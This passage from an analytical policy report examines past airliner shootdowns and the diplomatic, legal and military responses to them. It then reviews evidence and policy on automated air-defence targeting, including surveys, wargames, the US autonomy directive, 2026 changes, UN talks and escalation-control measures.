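| 1 | An unidentified aircraft ignored fighters that tried to guide it to an airfield, and flew on towards the Sea of Japan. Searchers have found signs of a possible crash. |
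| 2 | The state news agency publishes the same account without the possible crash. |
| 3 | Fighters fired warning shots, and radar lost the aircraft about ten minutes after it left. The flight was a planned American intelligence operation. |
| 6 | An interceptor carried out an order to "halt the flight". The pilots could not have known that the aircraft was civilian. |

The last statement expressed condolences but held American leaders entirely responsible. It also said the airliner had flown without navigation lights, although the fighter pilot had mentioned its lights in a radio recording that President Reagan played on television on 5 September.

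The American account was also misleading. On 4 September Reagan told congressional leaders that he had "definite proof" that the Soviets had intentionally shot down a civilian airliner. But by 2 September American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets thought they were chasing a reconnaissance aircraft for most or all of the flight, according to State Department letters that the Los Angeles Times reported in 1988. Nobody has established whether Reagan read that assessment. Each government was publicly accusing the other of a deliberate crime, and the later evidence supports neither accusation. ICAO found no sign that the airliner's crew knew they were off course, and found that the Soviet commanders had mistaken the aircraft for an RC-135.

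The American response was much milder than the speeches. According to a White House paper circulated with Reagan's address and summarised by Martynov, the United States would halt talks on several bilateral agreements, let a transport agreement lapse and try to isolate Aeroflot, the Soviet airline. None of these steps was military. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, a documentary history of those days, Secretary of State George Shultz had decided by 3 September to keep both the arms control talks and his meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, though Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to cancel the meeting. Reagan and Shultz also rejected a senator's idea of expelling Soviet spies, because Moscow would have expelled Americans in return.

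The dispute still worsened already poor relations between the United States and the Soviet Union that autumn. US Navy crews looking for the wreck reported that Soviet vessels manoeuvred dangerously close to them. Petrov's false alarm came on 26 September, and two days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said that recent events had dispelled any illusion that Reagan's policy might improve. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 1990 report in which a presidential advisory board found that the Soviet Union responded by raising the readiness of some of its nuclear forces. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles later that month, when new American missiles reached West Germany.

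The shootdown may have contributed to this fear, but how much is unclear. Soviet leaders had worried about a surprise attack since at least 1981, and the missiles would have arrived anyway. The case shows that a false positive can increase distrust between nuclear powers for months, and that both powers can limit the damage if they want to. Reagan had sent Andropov a personal letter in July and was trying to improve relations, but a president who wanted a confrontation could have used the same evidence to justify one.

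The full facts about KAL 007 took a decade to emerge. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders within about two months of the shootdown, and the government hid them. The South China Morning Post's *kal 007 real story* reports that officials serving Russian President Boris Yeltsin found the recorders in 1992 with the help of an old memo. That December the ICAO Council ordered its staff to complete the investigation they had begun in 1983, and Russia handed over the tapes in January 1993.

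### Iran Air 655: regret, a ceasefire and a lawsuit

The United States first announced that it had destroyed an F-14, then admitted within hours that it had shot down Iran Air 655. Reagan called the deaths a terrible tragedy but described the shooting as "a proper defensive action". Iran called it a deliberate massacre and took the case to the UN Security Council, which expressed distress but did not condemn anyone.

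Fifteen days after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that it had refused for a year. Some historians think the shootdown contributed, because Iranian leaders saw it as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side. If so, a false positive helped end the war. But Iran had also lost a series of battles that spring and was short of money, so it might have accepted the ceasefire anyway.

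Iran's armed forces did not retaliate, but investigators have considered revenge as a motive for two later attacks. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Early suspicion fell on a Palestinian group backed by Iran, but a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer and Libya later accepted responsibility. In March 1989 a pipe bomb exploded in a van driven by the wife of the Vincennes's captain. She escaped unhurt, and nobody has solved the case. The evidence is too weak to count either attack as retaliation, but a list of military responses could miss a covert one.

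In May 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled on any major issue. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim. It expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability. Although the United States had admitted the shootdown the same day, the dispute lasted seven and a half years, largely because the American government maintained that its captain had acted properly.

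### Malaysia Airlines 17 and Ukraine International 752

After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down in July 2014, the Netherlands had the strongest grievance, having lost 196 citizens. The Dutch and Australian governments considered sending troops to secure the crash site, which was in a war zone. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, dropped the idea as unrealistic, partly because an armed mission might have drawn the two countries into the fighting.

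Governments relied on sanctions and courts after Flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Two weeks later, the European Union restricted Russia's access to European banks, arms and oil technology. European governments had been discussing such measures for months, and the United States had announced similar ones the day before the crash, so the deaths probably sped up the sanctions and widened support for them. Russia vetoed a proposed UN tribunal in 2015. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and sentenced them to life in prison. In 2025 both ICAO's Council and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible, and Russia challenged the Council's decision at the International Court of Justice.

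The war in eastern Ukraine grew worse in the month after the crash, when regular Russian troops entered the fighting. But Ukrainian forces had been close to defeating the separatists, so Moscow had a strong reason to intervene regardless of the crash.

The shootdown of Ukraine International Flight 752 is the closest case to a test of whether a false alarm can turn a crisis into war, because Iran shot the plane down while expecting an American counterattack. Hours after the crash, President Trump said that Iran seemed to be standing down, and he responded to Iran's missile attack on American troops with sanctions.

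The shootdown did not put much pressure on either government to fight. None of the dead was American, and many were Iranian. Within two days Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that a missile had probably destroyed the aircraft and that this might have been unintentional. Most of the anger after Iran's admission was directed at Iran's own leaders, in street protests. The loss of an American airliner with 176 people on board would have put much more pressure on the US government to fight.

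The legal dispute has lasted far longer than the crisis. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the launcher to 13 years in prison and nine other people to shorter terms. Many of the families dismissed the proceedings as a sham. Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Ukraine sued Iran at the International Court of Justice in July 2023. Intent also remained in dispute. In 2021 an Ontario judge found, in a case that Iran did not defend, that the shooting was probably deliberate, while the Canadian government's own team found no evidence of premeditation.

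### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

After the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, Azerbaijan and Russia quarrelled from the start over Russia's denial rather than its intent. Russia first said that a collision with birds had damaged the plane. Three days after the crash, President Putin telephoned Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, and apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, without saying who had caused it. The next day Aliyev accused Russia of a cover-up. According to Fortune's *Azerbaijan says Russia shot at plane before crash* (2024), he said that "of course" the shooting was an accident, but demanded an apology, an admission of guilt, punishment of those responsible and compensation.

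Relations between Russia and Azerbaijan deteriorated for nine months. In late June 2025, Russian police arrested more than 50 people in raids in Yekaterinburg, and two Azerbaijanis died, Novaya Gazeta Europe reported. Azerbaijan arrested journalists from the Russian state outlet Sputnik and several other Russians, and Russia deported prominent members of its Azerbaijani community. Kitachaev (2025) argues in *After Months of Tension, Moscow and Baku Have Forgotten Their Differences* that both governments chose these targets because they cared little about the people affected. Both protected trade, which mattered more to them. Freight traffic between the two countries rose by 13% in the first half of 2025, and trade kept growing at double-digit rates.

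Putin admitted the role of Russian air defences when he met Aliyev on 9 October 2025. In the transcript published by the President of Azerbaijan (2025), he blamed a Ukrainian drone and "some technical malfunction" of the air defence system, and suggested that the missiles had self-destructed near the airliner. Kitachaev notes that this type of missile normally explodes close to its target, so a nearby explosion is not evidence of a malfunction. Aliyev thanked Putin and said he had never doubted that the investigation would be objective.

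Two months later Russia closed its criminal case without charging anyone, and Azerbaijan's foreign minister said this raised serious questions. The governments nevertheless announced a settlement on 15 April 2026. The text published by Azerbaijan's foreign ministry, *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" and mentions compensation. The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down* reports that the amount is secret. A Russian insurer had already paid the airline about a billion roubles (roughly $12 million) for the aircraft and paid survivors and families 358 million roubles. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* concludes that Azerbaijan got an admission and compensation but gave up on punishment. Миронов's *РФ и Азербайджан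 урегулировали все вопросы, связанные с авиакатастрофой AZAL* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 17 July 2026 that the two countries had settled every question about the crash.

The phrase "unintended operation" could mean that the launcher fired by itself, or that its crew fired on purpose at what they took for a drone. In July 2025 an Azerbaijani outlet published a leaked note, supposedly by a Russian captain, who took responsibility for passing on the final order to fire. If the note is genuine, somebody chose to fire and the official wording is misleading. Blaming the equipment made the settlement easier, because nobody had to be held responsible. Governments may use this explanation more often as air defence becomes more automated, whether or not it is true.

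### Why the absence of war is weak evidence

Five shootdowns without a war are too few to show that the risk of war is small. If each had the same independent chance of starting a war, the five cases alone would let us rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 45%. The real risk is probably much lower, but the evidence for that is in the details of the cases, such as Shultz's decision to keep the talks and the Dutch decision not to send troops.

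Those details also limit how far the finding applies. Iran in 1988 and Azerbaijan in 2024 were much weaker than the country that had fired, and had little to gain from fighting it. In 2014 and 2020 the missiles mostly killed people from countries outside the confrontation, or from the country that fired. Korean Air Lines 007 is the only case involving two roughly equal rivals. But the airline belonged to an American ally, and both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, so according to the first-strike model, neither had much to gain by attacking early. None of the five cases involved the most dangerous combination, in which two evenly matched rivals have already mobilised vulnerable forces and one shoots down the other's airliner.

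Two other incidents suggest that states show restraint less reliably than the table implies. In February 1973 Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan airliner that had strayed over Sinai, killing 108 people. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later said that the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had ordered an Egyptian submarine based in Libya to sink the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 on its way to Israel, and that Sadat himself had called the submarine back. In August 1999, a few weeks after India and Pakistan had fought in Kashmir, an Indian fighter shot down a Pakistani naval patrol aircraft, killing 16 people. The next day Pakistani forces fired a missile at Indian helicopters near the wreckage and missed. The 1999 case is an imperfect comparison because India had not mistaken the aircraft for something else and the dead were military, but it is relevant because Pakistan retaliated against a nuclear-armed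 rival when it had nuclear weapons itself.

A quick admission does not seem to have determined whether anyone retaliated, since nobody retaliated when the admission was slow either, but it may matter in a faster crisis. The Soviet Union's five days of evasion were harmless in a dispute that neither side meant to settle by force. Five days would be far too long if the other side were deciding overnight whether to disperse its aircraft or use them.

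In the two well-documented cases, and probably in the others, people decided what the aircraft was. The historical record therefore cannot show how a government would react if software had chosen the target.

### Who the public blames when a machine picks the target

*Algorithmic Aversion* describes a June 2022 survey experiment on mistaken killings by autonomous weapons. The 999 participants, all American adults, read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander had to choose between a drone whose pilot selected the target and one whose software did. Some participants also read how often each type had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations.

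| What participants learned about misidentification | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | 2.0 times | 13% |
| The autonomous drone's risk is slightly lower | 10.2 times | 61% |
| The autonomous drone's risk is much lower | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | 66% |

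(The last three shares are calculated from the reported odds and may be a few points off.) A small advantage in accuracy turned the tiny minority who preferred the autonomous drone into a majority. Some of the original reluctance seems to come from a belief that software makes more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300 people who received no figures, the average estimate of the risk of misidentification was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But error rates don't explain all of the reluctance, because most people still preferred the human pilot when the risks were equal.

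Some participants in the survey were also told that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone, but the two groups compared had only about 200 people each, so the study could have missed a change of several percentage points. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. People who held these views were no less likely to support using the drone.

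Such answers indicate how a government's own citizens might judge an automated weapon before any accident. The aftermath of a shootdown depends more on how citizens of the other country judge it once an accident has happened. *Algorithmic Aversion* cites psychological research in which people tolerated human errors more readily than machine errors. If this also applies to airliners, the victims' country might react more angrily to a mistake by software. Or it might find it easier to believe that nobody meant to kill. The survey cannot show which reaction is more likely, because no mistake had yet occurred in its scenario.

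### Automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed people as the targets of a threat. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read an ambiguous warning, then an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin would order the response. In the other, an AI system would carry it out automatically when Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. The two public samples each read one version, and Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

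The next table compares the automated threat with the threat under human control.

| | 800 members of the British public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024 | 117 British MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Support for crossing the line anyway | Lower | Lower (not significant) | 9 points lower |
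| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |

In the first sample, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 11% under the human one. The automated version included a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the later samples, which makes the comparison in those samples fairer.

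Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first sample, the share who thought nuclear use was likely rose from 35% after the ambiguous warning to 56% after an explicit threat of either kind, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose less, from about 34% after the ambiguous warning to 39% after either explicit threat.

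The answers about accidents are the most relevant to false alarms. The public thought automation would clearly raise the risk of using a nuclear weapon by mistake, while the MPs thought it would make little difference. The sample of MPs was small, but it was large enough to detect differences of about four points on another question, so it would probably have revealed an effect as large as the public's. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a country would do before it switched such a system on. That faith might be misplaced, because a very low error rate is hard to prove.

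The MPs' greater caution under the automated threat is harder to explain, since they did not think automation made nuclear use more likely. They may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that voters would forgive them more readily for giving in to an automated threat. The difference may also be partly chance, as it was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04.

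In the experiment's scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on, which real agencies might be unable to establish. No system in the scenario makes an error, so the answers measure respondents' fear of an accident and not how they would respond to one.

Findings about the public often hold for politicians too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 effects measured in both groups, in which more than 98% were in the same direction and almost 90% did not differ in size. Other studies have found larger gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, and the MPs' answers here fit that pattern.

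Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI that helps leaders decide on the use of force. They trusted it more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. This is evidence against the claim that soldiers simply defer to machines, but stated trust in a hypothetical system may differ from how officers behave when operating a real one. In a non-experimental survey that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, most of 85 experts thought that technologies such as AI raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. Their opinion carries some weight, although none of them has observed such a case.

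### Wargames

In a wargame, teams play governments or military staffs in an invented crisis and face the consequences of one another's decisions, which makes it somewhat more realistic than a questionnaire. Schwartz and Horowitz report a series of wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some teams could exploit a flaw in the computers that controlled the opponent's nuclear forces. Many did, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams with this ability launched a nuclear attack. These teams were using a deliberate cyberattack, not reacting to a false alarm, but the result supports the more general point that players may strike when they think they can prevent retaliation.

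A wargame published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is closer to the subject. Its players managed a crisis in East Asia with forces that included many autonomous systems. They changed the degree of autonomy to signal resolve, and RAND concluded that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. This shows how such escalation could happen, but a single game cannot show how often it would. The designers also decided what the machines would do, so the outcome partly reflects their assumptions.

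Researchers can also tell players and survey respondents that software misidentified an airliner and that nobody intended to shoot one down, whereas no government learns the facts that way. In September 1983, American leaders had tapes of the Soviet pilot's voice and an intelligence assessment that he had probably made a mistake, but they still told the public that he had known the plane was an airliner. Participants also do not have to face grieving families, an opposition party or generals who want to move the bombers. These pressures could make real leaders more aggressive than players, while the fear of a real war could make them more careful, so it is unclear whether hypothetical answers overstate or understate how aggressively leaders would respond.

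A more useful wargame would give many teams the same shootdown and randomly vary whether a person or a machine had misidentified the aircraft, how soon the other side admitted the shootdown, and how vulnerable each side's forces were. Even a few dozen teams could show whether these differences have a large effect on the decision to retaliate, though that would be too few to measure a one-in-a-hundred chance of war.

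## Measures against misidentification and the evidence for them

Governments cannot rely on the restraint that followed past shootdowns, so they have good reason to prevent new ones. Nobody has tested the main preventive measures in a controlled trial. Most of the evidence comes from accident investigations, which can show that a measure was missing but not how often it works.

### Closing airspace and warning airlines

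Closing the airspace keeps airliners on the ground, where a crew cannot mistake them for threats, and it does not cause any missed threats. It also raises the share of alerts that are real. The hypothetical system from earlier detects 95% of threats and flags one civil track in 10,000. If it handles 2,000 civil tracks a day and meets a real attack every ten days, about 32% of its alerts are real. If a closure cuts civil traffic to 20 tracks a day, that share rises to about 98%. The crew then has good reason to trust its alerts, so any airliner still flying, such as one already in the air when the closure began, is in more danger.

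Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state controls the airspace above its territory and can close it, but no state can close the airspace over the high seas, where the state that runs air traffic control can only issue warnings. Other governments can bar their own airlines from either kind of airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration did this a few hours before Iran shot down Ukraine International 752, according to OPSGROUP, an organisation that advises flight crews, but the ban covered only American operators. Ukraine, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and France issued their warnings in the following days and weeks.

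States have several reasons to delay closing their airspace. Clearing the sky before a missile strike would alert the enemy. A state that closes its airspace also loses overflight fees, strands passengers and in effect admits that it cannot keep the airspace safe. In July 2014, Ukraine closed the airspace over its eastern regions up to 32,000 feet, and three days later a missile hit Malaysia Airlines 17 at 33,000 feet. Dutch investigators concluded that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close that airspace at every altitude. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine immediately closed its whole airspace to civil flights, and no airliner shootdown has been recorded there since.

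Under ICAO's manual on conflict zones, revised in 2023, the state that manages the airspace should assess the risk with its armed forces, publish warnings and restrict flights where necessary. Airlines should also make their own assessment. This leaves the main decision with the government that has the most reasons to delay. A rule agreed beforehand could help, such as halting departures whenever air defences go to their highest alert. If that happened ten times a year for 12 hours each, departures would stop for about 1.4% of the year. Such a rule would have kept Flight 752 on the ground, but it would also reveal the alert to an adversary.

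Closing airspace can move the danger to other routes. After the loss of Flight 752, most airlines from outside the Middle East avoided Iran by flying either over Saudi Arabia and Egypt or over Turkey and the Caucasus. OPSGROUP noted that some of these routes also had warnings, and that crews might lose satellite navigation on the way.

Warnings that rely on pilots to act are weaker than airspace closures. In 1987 the United States published a notice asking pilots flying near its warships in the Gulf to monitor distress frequencies. The following year, the pilot of Iran Air 655 was probably not monitoring them.

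### Live flight data at the launcher

Civil flight data can prevent a crew from mistaking an airliner for a threat. The American ships in the Gulf in 1988 had no equipment to monitor civil air traffic control frequencies other than the distress frequency, so they could not hear Flight 655 talking to its controllers. The main risk of using civil flight data is that an attacker might imitate a scheduled flight and be missed. That risk is smaller if crews treat a match with a scheduled flight as a reason to check again before firing, not as proof that the aircraft is harmless.

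Iran had civil flight data in 2020. *Command and Control Failures* describes a military-led centre whose task was to send this data down through a national operations centre, regional sectors and coordinators at some airports. Iran has not explained where the launcher that shot down Flight 752 fitted into this structure. Even if the centre had passed on the data, it might have arrived too late, because the operator fired less than three minutes after the airliner took off. If four offices had each taken 45 seconds to relay news of the take-off, the news would have taken three minutes to reach him. An automatic feed to the operator's display would avoid this delay, so inspectors should check what the operator can see, not just whether a coordination centre exists.

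Bode and Watts argue that human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation and can scrutinise the system's choice. Civil flight data helps with the last two conditions because it gives operators evidence independent of the radar. It does little to help them identify friendly military aircraft, which often fly without broadcasting their position.

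### Displays and identity alerts

Better displays can reduce both false positives and missed threats, and they add little delay. The best evidence is the US Navy's simulator study of expert teams, though it was too small to show whether a display would prevent a rare fatal mistake.

An alert for changes in a track's number or identity might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, if the computer's reuse of the airliner's old number did mislead them, but there seems to be no public test of such an alert. Crews would soon ignore one that sounded at every routine change, so designers could limit it to tracks that somebody has queried or that the system has marked hostile. A display could also show how old an IFF reply is and how far away it came from, which would address the IFF errors on the Gettysburg and the Vincennes.

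### Who may fire, and who must confirm

Western air defence units commonly work under one of three orders. Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or when directly ordered to. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. An airliner with a failed transponder is fairly safe under the first two orders and in great danger under the third. Moving from "free" to "tight" prevents false positives, but an attacker that the crew cannot identify may get through.

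Firing restrictions work only if the crew follows them. Iran's procedures, as OPSGROUP quotes them, barred an operator from firing if he could not reach the coordination centre. The operator who shot down Flight 752 fired anyway after his call failed. A launcher that needs an electronic release from headquarters would have stopped him, but it would also be useless if an enemy destroyed the headquarters or jammed the link. A lock can also fail to prevent a launch. In 2003, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard, but an order meant only to ready the launchers led to the loss of an F/A-18.

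Backup communications would make strict approval rules safer. The Canadian investigators noted that Iran had not credibly explained why operators had no alternative line to their commanders. They could not tell whether the main radio had too little capacity or the officers at the other end were too busy to answer. A second radio would help only if capacity was the problem.

Requiring a second sensor or command post to confirm a threat can prevent false positives caused by a single faulty source, as it did in the American nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980. In the hypothetical system, adding an independent camera cut false positives a hundredfold but raised the share of threats missed from 5% to 10%. A lack of confirmation must also be able to stop a launch. In 1988, the captain of the frigate Sides judged Flight 655 harmless, but the captain of the Vincennes did not need his agreement to fire.

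### The cost of waiting

The main objection to these safeguards is that they could let a missile through. Suppose an interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting a sea-skimming missile and the crew has time for two attempts, giving a 96% chance of stopping it. If a 20-second check uses up the time for one attempt, the chance falls to 80%. Five times as many missiles would then get through, and a ship's crew could reasonably refuse to accept that.

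The same 20 seconds matter much less against an aircraft flying at 450 knots, which covers 2.5 nautical miles in that time. Supporters of safeguards therefore reply that the settings can vary with the type of threat and the level of alert. The next table gives example settings.

| What the radar measures | Time to decide | Peacetime or crisis | Open war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent from space at several kilometres a second | A few minutes at most | Automatic fire once two radars agree | The same |
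| Low flight at 300 metres a second, towards the ship | About 90 seconds | Fire after the crew approves | Automatic fire |
| Ordinary airliner speed and height | Often several minutes | Headquarters approves after checks against flight data and a second sensor | The crew approves after the same checks |

The rows use measurements rather than the software's labels because a rule that allowed automatic fire at "missiles" would not have protected the Tornado in 2003, which the Patriot had labelled a missile. The Tornado's speed would have been a better guide, since most anti-radiation missiles fly much faster than an aircraft preparing to land. Requiring two radars to confirm the fastest objects would guard against a false track like the one that led to the F/A-18's loss, unless the same interference affected both radars.

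This reply answers much of the objection, but three problems remain. A surprise attack comes while peacetime settings are in force, as happened to the Stark in 1987. An attacker can also fly through the airspace with the strictest rules. Extra settings add a source of error too, because crews have to know which one is active, and confusion over this contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

### American policy and its exemption for air defence

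The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under this policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

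Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Before development, they must verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", which would include airliners. However, most air defence systems seem to qualify for an exemption. It covers operator-supervised weapons used for local defence of occupied installations or crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft. The weapons must engage "materiel targets", and the attacks must be time-critical or so numerous that they could overwhelm the defenders. The limit to materiel targets does not exclude aircraft with people on board, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel.

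The 2023 version also exempted the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The speed of combat is a weak justification for the exemption, because the senior review takes place long before any engagement and skipping it saves a crew no time. A better argument is that the military understands such systems after operating them for decades, but the Patriot had been in service for about 20 years when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

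Exempt systems must still meet the directive's general requirements, which include a legal review, realistic tests against an adaptive adversary, trained operators and displays that clearly show the system's status. The military must also monitor for changes in conditions that call for new tests. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. Under the directive, developers should reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it states does not mean never engaging targets.

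Some of Golden Dome's ground-based interceptors might qualify for the exemption, because it includes networked defence in which the weapon is far from the installation it protects. But an interceptor in orbit that fires automatically at a missile rising over another country would be hard to describe as "local defense". It would probably need the senior review, unless the deputy secretary waived the review for urgent military need.

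### Changes in 2026

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no new version appeared to be public by early December. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick an American system into such an accident so that the host country would restrict or end American access to its bases. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this, but an attacker who can make a classifier miss a threat might also be able to make it flag an airliner.

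Other changes also favour speed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September order that requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The order speeds up approval to field these systems but does not change the rules for operating them. It also requires a signed explanation for each refusal, which gives officials a reason to approve systems they have doubts about.

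Oversight of military AI appears limited. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review of ten military AI projects by the US Government Accountability Office. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small, covers more than air defence and includes projects at an early stage. But a military that does not monitor a classifier may discover only after an accident that the classifier has become less accurate.

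Congress may set firmer rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require human supervision, a way to stop an engagement, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A new repository of failures and near misses could be the bill's most useful provision for air defence, because shootdowns are too rare to show which safeguards work and near misses are probably more common. But the testing office that would enforce much of this faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version is less specific. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had not settled the final bill in mid-November.

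### International rules

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, but Russia and China had not. Under the declaration, states should train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding and has no inspections. The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they do not show that the declaration has changed what any country does.

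UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules at the review conference in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

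Even a binding treaty might change little in air defence. The Red Cross, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Most air defence systems target objects, so they would probably be restricted, not banned. A draft from May 2025 would have states take measures against automation bias. Bode and Watts want the treaty to include their three conditions for human control, which would do more to protect airliners. Those conditions would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot observe how a crew uses its console.

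### Limiting escalation after an error

If prevention fails, hotlines, quick admissions and shared radar data are meant to keep the other government from mistaking the accident for an attack. In the earlier hypothetical example, there was a 20% chance that a government would think a shootdown was deliberate, and the overall chance of a larger fight was 1.8%. If prompt evidence cut the 20% to 5%, the overall chance would fall to 0.45%.

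A hotline meant to keep Israeli and Russian forces apart did not prevent the loss of a Russian reconnaissance aircraft off Syria in September 2018. Syrian air defences were firing at Israeli jets when they hit the aircraft by mistake, killing 15 people. Russia said that Israel had used the hotline less than a minute before its air strike, too late to move the aircraft, but Israel disputed this. Contact after the shootdown was more useful. President Putin spoke of "tragic accidental circumstances", and Israel's air force commander took his service's data to Moscow within three days. Russia still blamed Israel and sent Syria better air defences, but the two countries did not fight. The hotline may not be the reason, since neither country wanted to fight.

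A hotline also helps only if the countries use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two nuclear-armed countries had a military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India did not warn it, and India took two days to admit the launch publicly. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

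Quick admissions can be wrong. In 1988 the United States announced that it had shot down an F-14, but the aircraft was an Iranian airliner. A government could avoid such errors by first stating only that its forces fired and that it is investigating. It may hesitate to admit even this because it fears compensation claims or public anger, or because its own commanders have not told it the truth. Past shootdowns do not show that a quick admission prevents retaliation, but the drawbacks of admitting quickly are small compared with the harm of a war.

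Shared radar data can settle some disputes faster than a statement from the government that fired the missile. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in a Polish village during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and some early reports blamed Russia. By the next day, Poland and NATO had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, partly because allied forces had tracked it. Rivals find it harder to share radar data because it reveals how well their radars work. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging missile-warning data, but it never opened.

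Joint investigations are too slow to calm a crisis in its first days, but they can limit the dispute that follows. Under international rules, the state where an airliner crashes leads the accident investigation, so Iran investigated a shootdown by its own forces. Ukraine let the Netherlands lead the investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which made the findings more credible outside Russia. Rivals could agree in advance that a third country will lead whenever one of them may have shot down an airliner. Investigators would also need recordings of what the crew who fired saw and heard. Those from the Vincennes were not fully kept, and Iran has not released its own.
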